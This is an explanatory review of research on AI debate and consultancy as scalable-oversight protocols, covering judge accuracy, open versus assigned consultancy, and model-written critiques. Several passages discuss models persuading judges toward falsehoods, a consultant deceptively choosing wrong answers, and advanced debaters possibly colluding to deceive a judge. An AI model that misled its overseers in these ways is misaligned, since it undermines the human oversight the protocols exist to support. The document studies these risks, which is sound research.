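On the 400 questions, debate closed about 60% of the gap. It therefore made up for much of what the judge could not read, but there was no sign that it led to better answers than a judge could reach by reading the text alone.

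Human judges scored 88% after a debate, but this isn't directly comparable to the 89% for people who read the story. The 89% comes from the original QuALITY study, whose readers chose among four options on the hard questions in general. Khan and colleagues used only questions that all unhurried readers had answered correctly, and they expect people with the text to score above 89% on these. If such readers scored 100%, debate would have closed 70% of the gap for people.

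Before settling on hidden stories, the team tried debate with nothing hidden from the judge. With GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, accuracy on nine of ten benchmarks was lower than with the best ordinary method of prompting a single model. A weaker judge, Claude 2, also gained nothing from reading debates between GPT-4 debaters. Debate's success on the stories is therefore little evidence of how well it works on tasks where the judge lacks skill. Kenton and colleagues later studied such tasks in their nine-task comparison.

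### Reluctant liars and light persuasive pressure

RLHF had trained the debaters to be honest, and they often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Concessions inflate the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues point out that if the wrong side always conceded, accuracy would be 100%, but the protocol would still be useless on questions where the model did not know the answer. They reduced concessions by choosing which wrong answers to use and repeatedly revising the prompts, but small changes could bring them back. Rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt produced concessions on an extra 3% of questions.

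The right side's advantage may also come partly from the debaters' own beliefs. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue better for positions they already hold. A debater who has read the story usually knows the right answer, so the hidden-text experiments cannot separate the effect of truth from the effect of belief. The difference would matter for questions that the debaters themselves get wrong.

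Later models are better at arguing for falsehoods. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz. It was more persuasive than humans paid to persuade in both directions, making people's answers more accurate when it argued for the truth and less accurate when it argued for falsehoods. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models persuaded people who were unsure of an answer equally well towards truth and falsehood. Truth had an advantage mainly when the person was already confident of it, and this advantage may shrink as models become more persuasive. These experiments had no opposing debater, so they mostly strengthen the case against consultancy. They also make it risky to assume that the right side will keep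 its advantage in debate, which may have depended on models being bad at arguing for falsehoods.

Best-of-N also applies only mild optimization pressure. It can only choose among arguments the model already writes, whereas training could lead a debater to strategies it would rarely try otherwise, including ones that exploit the judge's weaknesses. The levelling-off at N = 16 means the team observed the trend over a limited range. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) kept the same stories and measures but evolved debate strategies to be persuasive.

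### When debaters are more capable than the judge

In the main tests with a model judge, GPT-4-Turbo judged copies of itself, so the judge had less information than the debaters but the same ability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied ability as well. They had more than a dozen models play both debater and judge in three-round debates on 20 questions from each of four datasets, including QuALITY. They gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater, counting a win for the debater when the judge got the answer wrong. They compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply.

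On three of the datasets, more capable models were better judges but not better at misleading the judge. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, capability made little difference in either role. Engels and colleagues consider this promising, because a specialised judge might remain effective against very persuasive debaters. Stronger debaters made little difference to the judge's accuracy here, which is a weaker result than in the hidden-story tournament, where they made the judge more accurate. With 20 questions per dataset, a moderate trend in either direction would be easy to miss.

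The team also used the fitted ratings to estimate how well oversight would work across a larger gap if it were done in steps. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. At a gap of 400 Arena points, where people would prefer the stronger model's reply about ten times in eleven, debate had a 51.7% chance of success with the best number of steps. The other three games in the study ranged from 9.4% to 13.5%, but random play almost never wins those games, while a judge who picks a side at random in a debate is right half the time.

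At that gap, then, debate provided almost no oversight relative to chance. A single step was one of the options, so the weaker model judging on its own would also have succeeded at most 51.7% of the time. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so the estimate is an extrapolation that assumes the fitted trends continue in a straight line. Engels and colleagues also assume that the two debaters compete, and warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

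## Mathematics, logic and science questions with nothing hidden

When nothing is hidden, debaters have no text to quote that the judge hasn't seen, so they can help the judge only through their reasoning. Khan and colleagues saw no benefit from debate in their brief trials of such questions, but in most of those trials the judge was as capable as the debaters. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested weaker judges on a much larger scale and found that debate gave at best a small benefit over letting the judge answer alone.

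### Nine tasks and four judges

The team built nine tasks from existing tests, sampled 128 questions for each, and gave every question two options, one right and one wrong.

| Type | Task | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY | Questions about long stories |
| Hidden text | BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles |
| Hidden text | GPQA with explanations | Very hard science questions, where the hidden text is an expert's explanation of the right answer |
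| Nothing hidden | GPQA | Very hard science questions without the explanation |
| Nothing hidden | MMLU | School and college exam questions in many subjects |
| Nothing hidden | GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics problems |
| Nothing hidden | PrOntoQA | Logical deductions from invented premises |
| Nothing hidden | TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models to repeat popular falsehoods |
| Nothing hidden, with images | MMMU | College-level questions that combine text and images |

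For most multiple-choice tests, the team picked the wrong option at random from the original list, whereas Khan and colleagues had picked the most tempting one. Two tasks needed new wrong answers. For GSM8K, an older Gemini model wrote 32 short programs to solve each problem, and the team ran them and kept one that produced the right number and one that did not. For PrOntoQA, whose premises are statements such as "Fae is a cat", the team took a valid chain of deductions and swapped "is" and "is not" in its statements.

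Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest model in the study, served as the consultant and as both debaters. Debates had three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per speech, and both debaters wrote at the same time. Pro 1.5 wrote four versions of each debate speech and chose the one it rated most persuasive. The consultant argued for the right answer in one session and for the wrong answer in another.

The judges were Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google; OpenAI's GPT-3.5; Gemini Pro 1.0; and Pro 1.5 itself. Only Pro 1.5 could process images, so on MMMU the judge was always as capable as the debaters. Answering on its own, Pro 1.5 answered 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden correctly and 71% of the image questions. On the hidden-text tasks, it answered 88% correctly when it could read the text.

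### Debate compared with no help

The earlier result with stories also held across the hidden-text tasks. Debate made three of the four judges more accurate than without help, and every judge did best when it read the text itself. When nothing was hidden, only GPT-3.5 was significantly more accurate after a debate than without help.

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, text hidden | Debate against direct answering, nothing hidden |
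|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 the most informative judges. They suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters, so debate had no gap in ability to close. This is reasonable, but it leaves only one positive result, GPT-3.5's, and that result would not be significant under the simplest correction for testing four judges, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. On the image questions, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly either (p = 0.11).

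Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every type of task, although for the image questions the paper's main text describes the difference as significant and an appendix does not. But when nothing is hidden, a judge can ignore the consultant and answer the question itself. Pro 1.5 would have done better that way. Of the three conditions, it was most accurate with no help and least accurate after a consultancy, with debate in between. Beating a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is therefore weak evidence that debate helps on these questions. When the consultant argued for the answer it would give, judges were about as accurate as in the matching form of debate.

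### Why the gain mostly disappears

One of the published debates, from BoolQ, is about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. The debater arguing for "yes" claims that the cystic duct is a component of the common bile duct, so the two are essentially one structure. The debater arguing for "no" quotes the sentence from the hidden article that describes the common bile duct as forming where the cystic duct joins another duct. A judge who knows no anatomy can settle the question from that sentence.

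In a PrOntoQA debate, the judge has all the premises from the start, so a debater has no new facts to reveal. A debater can point to a step that doesn't follow, but the judge must then work out whether the objection is right, and it may lack the skill to do that.

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Pro 1.5, their best judge, had got wrong. A logical error by the judge caused 11 of the 12 failures on PrOntoQA. The honest debater was at fault in only one, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. By contrast, in most of the failures in Khan and colleagues' hidden-story debates, the honest debater chose quotations poorly. Better debaters could fix many of those failures, but they would help less when a judge reads the right objection and fails to act on it. Elasky and colleagues later found a similar problem in two of the five pairs of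 models they tested on code and logic, where the judges tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

The 12 failures on TruthfulQA had more varied causes. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading that suited its answer. Two failures were due to poor arguments from the honest debater, two to an inattentive judge and one to a logical error. In the remaining case, the judge could not have decided without an outside source.

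A judge without a source sometimes has to go by how a speaker behaves. In a published consultancy about when a computer first beat a professional at the board game Go, the consultant had to defend 1996. The judge asked for the names of the program and the player. The consultant named a program, Handtalk, but no player, and then said only that the win had happened in the 1990s. The judge took the evasion as a sign of a false claim and correctly chose the other option, 2016. Such questioning works against careless lies, but it is less useful against a consultant who would invent a player's name.

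There is also less to gain when nothing is hidden. Let a be the judge's accuracy when it answers alone, c the share of its wrong answers that a debate corrects, and o the share of its right answers that a debate overturns. Then

accuracy after the debate = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

A judge who can only guess has a = 0.5, so debate helps if it corrects a larger share of the judge's wrong answers (c) than it overturns of the right ones (o). A judge who is right 84% of the time, as Pro 1.5 was on the text-only questions, has more than five right answers for every wrong one. If debates change 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, they must correct more than 26% of its wrong answers to break even. Even a fairly good debate can therefore lower the accuracy of a judge who already knows most of the answers.

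### Changes that made little difference

The team varied the set-up to find out whether some detail was holding debate back. None of the changes consistently improved accuracy.

- *Reasoning by the judge.* The judge normally gave its answer without writing anything else. Letting it reason in writing first made no difference or made it less accurate. This is surprising, because checking a deduction usually takes several steps. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weaker judges who reason for themselves disregard the better reasoning of the debaters.
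- *Examples.* Showing the judge six worked examples did not significantly help. With the longer prompt, Gemma 7B stopped giving usable answers to debates on three of the tasks.
- *Order of the answers.* Judges often favoured one position over the other, and did so more in debates than under other protocols. Holding each debate in both orders did not change average accuracy, so the team suggests that randomising the order is enough.
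- *Order of speaking.* It made no significant difference whether the debaters wrote at the same time or one after the other, although the second speaker can answer the first one's last argument and not the reverse.
- *Best-of-4.* Using each debater's first attempt instead of the best of four versions did not make judges substantially less accurate.

The last result matters most for training, because best-of-4 seemed to make debaters more persuasive without making verdicts more accurate. The team calls this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, but best-of-4 is only very light training. In 2026 Kenton and colleagues trained models on competition-style mathematics and found that the main benefit of debate emerged during training, so tests with prompted debaters could miss it.

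### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate on questions about stories hidden from them. To see whether this held elsewhere, Kenton and colleagues sampled 512 pairings among five debaters: the four models that served as judges, and Pro 1.5 with best-of-4. Each side made only an opening statement. Pro 1.5 judged these debates, and the team calculated Elo ratings from its verdicts.

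On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, though the trend was weaker than in the earlier study. When nothing was hidden, the debaters' ratings were close together and judge accuracy hardly varied. According to the team, a judge who can't see the text depends on what the debaters tell it, so their quality matters more.

All five debaters had higher ratings when arguing for the right answer, and the advantage tended to be clearest when nothing was hidden. A judge who already knows the answer will side with whoever defends it, so the honest side can win most debates even if the arguments have no effect. Unless the judge is also more accurate with debate than alone, the advantage doesn't show that debate works. Unlike on the hidden stories, the advantage didn't clearly grow with the debater's rating on these tasks.

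The ratings may not measure skill reliably. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and the team speculates that models prefer arguments from their own model family.

### Judges without practice

Kenton and colleagues offer another explanation for the weak results. Developers train and select models largely on question-answering tests, and users mostly ask them questions too. Judging a debate is much less like what the models were trained to do. If so, direct answering has an unfair advantage, and debate might outperform it once developers train models to judge debates.

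Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because the same judges were equally inexperienced on the hidden-text tasks, and debate helped three of them there. It could still lower accuracy on every task, with quoted evidence more than making up for the loss only when a text is hidden. That the six examples didn't help is slight evidence against the explanation, but so few examples are a poor substitute for training. A better test would train judges on debates, then compare their accuracy with debate and with direct answering on the same questions, ideally using debates from models they haven't seen.

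Human judges offer a partial test, since nobody has trained them on exam-style question answering the way developers train models. The team recommended a study with human judges, and one using much newer models appeared in 2026.

### Replications with newer models

The models in the 2024 study are obsolete, and many of its questions are now so easy that they no longer separate strong models from weak ones. When Elasky and colleagues looked for tests in 2026, most of those available either had unreliable answer keys or were saturated, meaning that models already scored near the maximum.

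Two experiments repeated the comparison on GSM8K. The first used 100 problems with generated wrong solutions, seven models as debaters and four as judges. Judges were only slightly more accurate after single-turn debates than after consultancies, and not consistently more accurate than when they answered directly. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. The judges also disagreed about which debater was least persuasive. Both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last, and both GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last.

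The second experiment came from the same project. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) used stronger debaters, some with calculators, and GPT-4o-mini as a judge without one. They argue that judge accuracy is a poor way to compare protocols, because a judge that accepted whatever answer a strong model chose would score very well with today's mostly truthful models while providing no oversight. They instead propose the *agent score difference*, which measures how much better a model scores with the judge when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one.

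For direct answering and for a debate between copies of one model writing at the same time, the version of the score they report reduces to

agent score difference = 4p − 2

where p is the average probability that the judge gives to the right answer. A judge who always says 50% scores 0 and a perfect one scores 2. Direct answering scored 1.24, and debates of this kind scored 1.38 and 1.42. These scores correspond to an average p of about 0.81 without help and 0.85 after a debate. This is a more favourable result for debate than the earlier one, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as small and demonstrative. The calculators also gave some debaters a tool the judge lacked, so the gap was not purely one of skill.

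Consultancy scored 0.28 to 0.37, far below direct answering. A single argument for one side, with no questions from the judge, scored 1.23. The researchers conclude that questioning a consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate. But they also told consultants that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct, while the models that made a single argument received the debaters' instructions, which did not include this. Part of the difference in scores may therefore come from the instructions.

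Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also report that more persuasive debaters gave the right side a larger advantage, unlike in the first GSM8K experiment. But their measure of persuasiveness gives more weight to the side on which a model scores better. When a model debates a copy of itself, this measure automatically rises as the judge becomes more accurate, so the link is partly a result of how they calculate persuasiveness.

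The most recent evidence on science questions comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the safety concerns around mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with no text hidden from the judge. Each judge chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

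| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Human participants | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |

The two models started with almost the same accuracy, but debate raised one's accuracy and lowered the other's, so how much a judge already knows doesn't determine whether debate will help it. At least on these questions, newer models therefore still show the mixed results seen in 2024.

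People gained the most, as the explanation about training would predict. But they also started below chance, so they had many more wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to lose. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations. Even after the debates, people were about 27 percentage points less accurate than GPT-5.2 on its own.

People don't always benefit from hearing both sides, either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 participants hard two-option questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it, and the other half only chatted. The arguments gave no overall advantage, although they improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. This was a harder comparison than one with people answering unaided, because both groups could ask the model for help. The opposing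 arguments also came without rebuttals.

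## Who chooses the answer to defend

In most of the experiments so far, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. In nearly all of those consultancies, the experimenters made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) still assigned its consultant to argue that a claim was true or that it was false. But when someone asks a chatbot a question, it normally argues for the answer it chose itself. When consultants can also choose which answer to defend, debate's advantage is much smaller.

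### A judge who always agrees

On 100 two-option questions, a judge who always sides with the consultant would score 50% if the consultant were assigned the wrong answer on 50 of them. If the consultant instead chose which answer to defend and was right on 84, the same judge would score 84%. In both cases the judge accepts every wrong answer the consultant defends, so its false positive rate is 100%. If judges were right 80% of the time after a debate, debate would score 30 points higher than assigned consultancy and 4 points lower than open consultancy.

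The general formula is

judge accuracy = q × t + (1 − q) × (1 − f)

where q is the share of questions on which the consultant defends the right answer, t is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f is the false positive rate. Assigning the answer fixes q at 0.5, so accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones count equally. When a knowledgeable consultant chooses, q is high, and the judge's accuracy depends mostly on what the consultant knows.

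Real judges often lean towards agreeing with the consultant. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, before any training, GPT-4-Turbo agreed 72% of the time with a consultant whose answer was assigned. The consultant is right in only 50 of every 100 such sessions, so a judge that agrees in 72 is wrong in at least 22, and its accuracy cannot exceed 78%.

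The hidden-story experiments by Khan and colleagues show how much it could matter who chooses the answer. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo was 76% accurate after a debate and 54% accurate after a consultancy in which the consultant was assigned an answer to defend. But a judge who accepted, without any oversight, the answer GPT-4-Turbo chose after reading the story would presumably have been about 92.5% accurate.

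### The case for open consultancy

Fabien Roger argued in *Open consultancy* (2024) that debate researchers should use the open form as their baseline, even when they worry that the consultant may be deceptive. His proposal also uses it to train the consultant, which picks an answer and justifies it. The judge estimates how likely that answer is to be right, and the estimate becomes the consultant's reward. After training, the user takes the consultant's choice as the final answer, without a verdict from the judge.

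A consultant that maximises this reward defends whichever answer it can make more convincing. Let c be the probability the judge gives to the right answer after hearing the best case for it, and w the probability it gives to the wrong answer after hearing the best case for that one. If the consultant knows both numbers, it picks the right answer whenever c is greater than w. In assigned consultancy, the judge can still be wrong when c is greater than w. If c is 0.9 and w is 0.7, the judge accepts whichever answer the consultant is assigned and is right half the time, while an open consultant is right every time.

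Roger also describes situations in which open consultancy beats debate. In one, the models argue by quoting from a large collection of texts, and the judge reads only Spanish. A Spanish quotation that supports the right answer makes the judge certain of it, and any other quotation leaves the judge at 50%. The models have no information about the judge's language. If 2% of the questions have Spanish texts, then after a debate the judge picks the right answer on those and guesses on the rest, for an accuracy of 51%. An open consultant receives an average reward of 0.51 for defending right answers and, we assume, 0.50 for defending wrong ones. The difference is tiny, but the consultant has no way to identify the questions with Spanish texts, so it always does better to defend the right answer. Once it has learned this in training, it chooses the right answer 100% of the time.

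Open consultancy may have another advantage on problems that need a long calculation, since the consultant can do the calculation before choosing which answer to defend. A debater who must defend a particular answer has little reason to start a calculation whose result it can't predict, because half the time the result will support its opponent's answer.

The method fails when a wrong answer is at least as convincing as the right one. If w is greater than c, training rewards the wrong answer. If they are equal, a deceptive consultant can choose the wrong answer every time without losing reward, whereas assigning the answer would keep the judge's accuracy at 50%. Roger replies that anyone who knew a question was like this should toss a coin instead of consulting a model. Debate shares two other weaknesses. A few wrong answers may cause a catastrophe before training corrects them, and a model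 may avoid trying good arguments during training, so that training never reinforces them.

If the judge learns that the consultant is usually right, it may come to trust every answer, and the consultant then gets the maximum reward whichever answer it defends. Roger therefore wants the judge to score each justification as if a coin toss had decided which answer the consultant defended.

Readers of the post raised a more basic objection, that an argument's persuasiveness depends on the protocol. One reader described a model that writes a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A non-expert might accept either proof alone, but could not accept both after seeing them together. The Spanish example leaves out this benefit of comparison, because a judge who cannot read either quotation gains nothing from seeing both. Roger conceded that debate will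 probably work better for very capable models, largely because arguments interact, but thought only experiments could show when and on which tasks this starts to matter.

Another reader, who had worked on the consultancy experiments, defended assigning the answers. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, which makes it hard to detect any difference in how much the judge learns from each protocol. The difference is easier to see when the assigned answer is right only half the time. This researcher had never intended assigned consultancy for practical use, and added that debaters can choose their answers too. A model could defend the answer it predicts will win, with the next most likely answer as its opposition. Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a way to learn how to improve debate, but not as the alternative that debate has to beat in practice.

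### When models defended their own answers

In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with *open debate*, in which one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer the model would itself give and the other has to oppose it.

This comparison reused existing sessions. It treated the answer that Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly, with access to the text if the task had one, as the model's choice. It kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched that choice. For open debate, it kept the existing debates and labelled the debater defending the chosen answer as the protagonist.

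The model's choice was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the image questions. A judge who accepted every choice would have got these scores. On every type of task, judges sided with the open consultant at least as often as with the protagonist in a debate.

Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy when answers were assigned, but not in the open versions, where the debater or consultant chose which answer to defend. On hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after open debate. On tasks with no hidden text, the strongest judge was about equally accurate after either, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy. Debate's advantage appears only when right and wrong choices are counted separately. Judges found open consultants about equally convincing whether they had chosen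 correctly or not. In open debate, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

An invented example shows how these differences can cancel out. Suppose the model chooses correctly on 84 of 100 questions.

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices the judge accepts | 95% | 88% |
| Wrong choices the judge accepts | 95% | 60% |
| Judge accuracy | 81% | 80% |

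Accuracy is almost the same under both protocols, but the judge accepts about 15 of the 16 wrong answers after consultancy and about 10 after debate. If the verdicts are used as rewards, open consultancy reinforces nearly all of the model's mistakes. Debate reinforces fewer of them but also withholds rewards from more right answers.

Kenton and colleagues also compared open with assigned consultancy. Judges were about equally accurate in both when the consultant defended the right answer, but less accurate in open consultancy when it defended the wrong one. The team's explanation is that a strong model tends to make mistakes on harder questions, whereas wrong answers are assigned on easy and hard questions alike. Another possibility is that models argue better for answers they would have chosen. On either explanation, experiments with assigned answers overestimate how often a judge would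 catch a model's real mistakes.

The filtering limits what we can conclude from these results. The consultant and the judge had both received the instructions for assigned roles, so the experiment does not show how a judge behaves when it knows that the consultant picked its own answer. Such a judge might well defer more. The open debate verdicts are reused from the ordinary debates, so only the split between right and wrong choices is new. The consultants were also not trained to choose the more convincing answer, which is the step Roger's argument depends on. The 2024 results therefore cannot settle Roger's prediction, given a 70% chance, that open consultancy with such training would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on the QuALITY stories.

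### Both sides without a debate

Debate also differs from consultancy because the judge hears a case for each answer and the two sides can reply to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* separated these features by adding two forms of consultancy. The test used 433 questions about stories the judge could not see.

| Protocol | What the judge does | Judge accuracy |
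|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Reads a case for one assigned answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Judges a case for each answer separately, and the experimenters average the two verdicts | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Reads both cases together, though neither consultant has seen the other's | 75% |
| Debate | Reads both cases together, after each debater has seen and answered the other's opening | 77% |

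Averaging the two verdicts helps because it corrects for a judge who believes whichever consultant it hears. Suppose the judge gives answer A 80% after hearing the case for A, and gives answer B 70% after hearing the case for B. In single consultancy, it accepts the defended answer both times and is right only once. The second verdict leaves A with 30%, so the average gives A 55%. If the right answer usually has the stronger case, the average usually favours it.

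Averaging accounts for four of the nine points between single consultancy and debate, and reading the cases side by side accounts for another three, which leaves at most two for the replies. Differences in training may also explain those two points, because the researchers trained the consultants to persuade a judge unopposed and the debaters to win against an opponent. They suggest that training against an opponent discourages tricks that exploit the judge. Accuracy was the same in their one-turn and two-turn debates, which also suggests that the replies added little.

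On these stories, most of the benefit came from giving the judge a case for each answer, which makes sense when the judge mainly needs evidence from a text it cannot read. Replies might still help on a task where the judge has to find an error in a proof.

Elasky and colleagues used the term "double consultancy" for a different control, which they tested on programming problems. Two consultants each wrote and defended a solution without seeing the other's, and the judge ruled on both. With a stronger judge (Qwen3.5-35B), macro-F1 rose from 0.695 with one consultant to 0.717 with two, which is not a significant change. With a weaker judge (Qwen3-4B), it fell from 0.694 to 0.638 (p = 0.003). Adding a critic helped the stronger judge far more than adding a second consultant did.

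This control tests whether debate does better only because more models do more work. The judge may still not hear opposing cases, because two copies of a model can make the same mistake and both defend it. Elasky and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and did not repeat it on their logic puzzles.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also use the judge who accepts every answer as their main example in arguing against judge accuracy as a metric. They call this protocol OpenTrust. In a small test on grade-school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time. A future model with other aims might not, and OpenTrust would do nothing to stop it. Assigning the answers avoids this problem, but they consider it a weak baseline because comparing debate with it mostly shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing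 one side that is wrong half the time.

Their agent score difference asks how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth. Let T be the probability that the judge gives to the right answer when the model argues for it, and F the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer when the model argues for that. Then

agent score difference = log T − log F

If a judge believes a truthful model with probability T = 0.8 and a lying one with probability F = 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, T and F are both 1, so the difference is 0 however often the model is honest. T and F come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to 1. They do add up to 1 in a debate between copies of one model writing at the same time, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the experimenters score.

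For their experiment, the team replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which cannot become infinite. The formula they print for this version simplifies to 2(T − F), so their scores mean that arguing for the truth gained a debater about 70 percentage points of the judge's belief, and an assigned consultant, who had different instructions, about 16. In this small experiment, a single argument without questions rewarded honesty no more than direct answering did (61 points against 62). Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues interpret direct answering as a reward for agreeing with what the judge already believes, and the single argument as a simple model of RLHF.

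The squared-error version is closer to the older measure than it looks. In assigned consultancy, the judge gives the right answer an average probability p of (T + 1 − F)/2, so the score equals 4p − 2, as it does for debate and direct answering. The new score therefore ranks protocols in the same order as p. Unlike accuracy, it gives credit for the judge's degree of belief. It also does not depend on how honest current models are, as open consultancy does.

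A protocol can also reward lying on some questions even if it favours the truth on average. Suppose one protocol gives the truth an advantage (T − F) of 0.2 on every question, while another gives it 0.6 on 80 questions out of 100 and −0.2 on the other 20. The second has the higher average, 0.44, but a model that always picks the more rewarding answer would lie on those 20 questions, whereas it would never lie under the first protocol. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should look at the worst scores as well as the average, because a single harmful output, such as a piece of vulnerable code, could cause a catastrophe.

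Their measure also relies on models arguing for a falsehood when told to. If a model argues for it less persuasively than it could, F comes out too low and the protocol looks safer than it is.

### Choosing the baseline

Assigned consultancy is the right comparison for a study of deception, because it makes the consultant defend the wrong answer in half the sessions. But the usual accuracy figure combines these with the honest sessions, so a judge who always rejects the consultant's answer scores 50%, the same as one who always accepts it. The useful figure is how often the judge accepts the wrong answer when the consultant defends it. If debate lowers that figure, a comparison with double consultancy can show whether the judge needed the debaters' replies to each other or only a case for the other answer.

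Assigned consultancy is too weak a baseline for ordinary use. People can already ask a model for its own answer and accept it, so debate should beat both open consultancy and the accuracy of the model alone. The model's accuracy can be hard to beat. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and after questioning it they answered 71% of the questions correctly. They would have scored 75% by accepting the answer the model gave when asked directly. When answers are assigned, accepting them yields only 50%, so those experiments cannot show whether a protocol improves on accepting the model's own answer.

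If the verdicts will serve as a training signal, the baseline should again be open consultancy, since training rewards answers the model produces itself. Elasky and colleagues chose it because it lacks a critic but isn't weakened by forcing the model to defend answers it rejects. The comparison should use the false positive rate and the share of right answers rejected rather than overall accuracy. Even then, a test with prompted models covers only the mistakes they make today. Training may teach a consultant to prefer answers that are easy to defend over ones it believes, and an experimenter can find that out only by training one.

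## Written critiques for human evaluators of summaries and code

Critiques suit work with no fixed list of options, such as a summary or a computer program, because a critic only has to say what is wrong with an answer. OpenAI tested written critiques with paid human evaluators in two studies, one on summaries in 2022 and one on code in 2024. In both, critiques from a model helped people find more flaws, but neither team could show that the critiques also helped people pick the better of two answers.

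### Critiques of summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) used summaries that cover one aspect of a passage. For example, one summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the kingdom is in a video game.

The team trained its models to imitate people. Contractors first wrote questions and summaries, then criticised summaries written by a model, and finally marked which of the model's own critiques were valid and helpful. The training data for this task included about 15,000 human critiques and 42,000 judgments of helpfulness. The same model learned to write summaries, identify whether a summary had any flaws, write critiques and rate them. Its critiques of its own summaries are self-critiques, so the critic has no knowledge that the summariser lacks.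 The team used no reinforcement learning, so training did not reward the critic for persuading anyone.

In the main experiment, evaluators listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Some also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Each question came with three summaries: one the model wrote, one a person wrote honestly, and one in which the same person deliberately hid a flaw.

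Evaluators who read the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries, in about the same time. With critiques, they found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, often omissions, but evaluators also found more of the serious ones. Larger models wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. Even the best model's critiques were clearly less helpful than human ones.

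A longer list of flaws could just mean that evaluators accepted whatever the model suggested. The misleading summaries make it possible to check this, because their writers knew what they had hidden. Evaluators found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without, each with a standard error of about 5 points. The writers also judged the evaluators' other objections, and found 71% valid with critiques and 73% without.

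But if the share of invalid objections stays constant, a longer list contains more of them. The number of valid objections per misleading summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. An invalid objection does little harm when the summary is misleading, because the summary deserves a low rating anyway. It matters more when the summary is sound, and the experiment had no set of summaries known to be sound. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

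### Flaws a model detects but doesn't state

A critic is of limited use if it leaves out flaws that the model could detect. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities: generating an answer (G), discriminating between good and bad answers (D), and critiquing an answer so that a person can see what is wrong with it (C). To put all three on the same scale, they measured the quality of the answers that each ability produces:

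- *G:* the model writes one answer.
- *D:* the model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
- *C:* the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person rates how severe each criticism is, treating invalid ones as the least severe, and the answer with the milder criticism wins.

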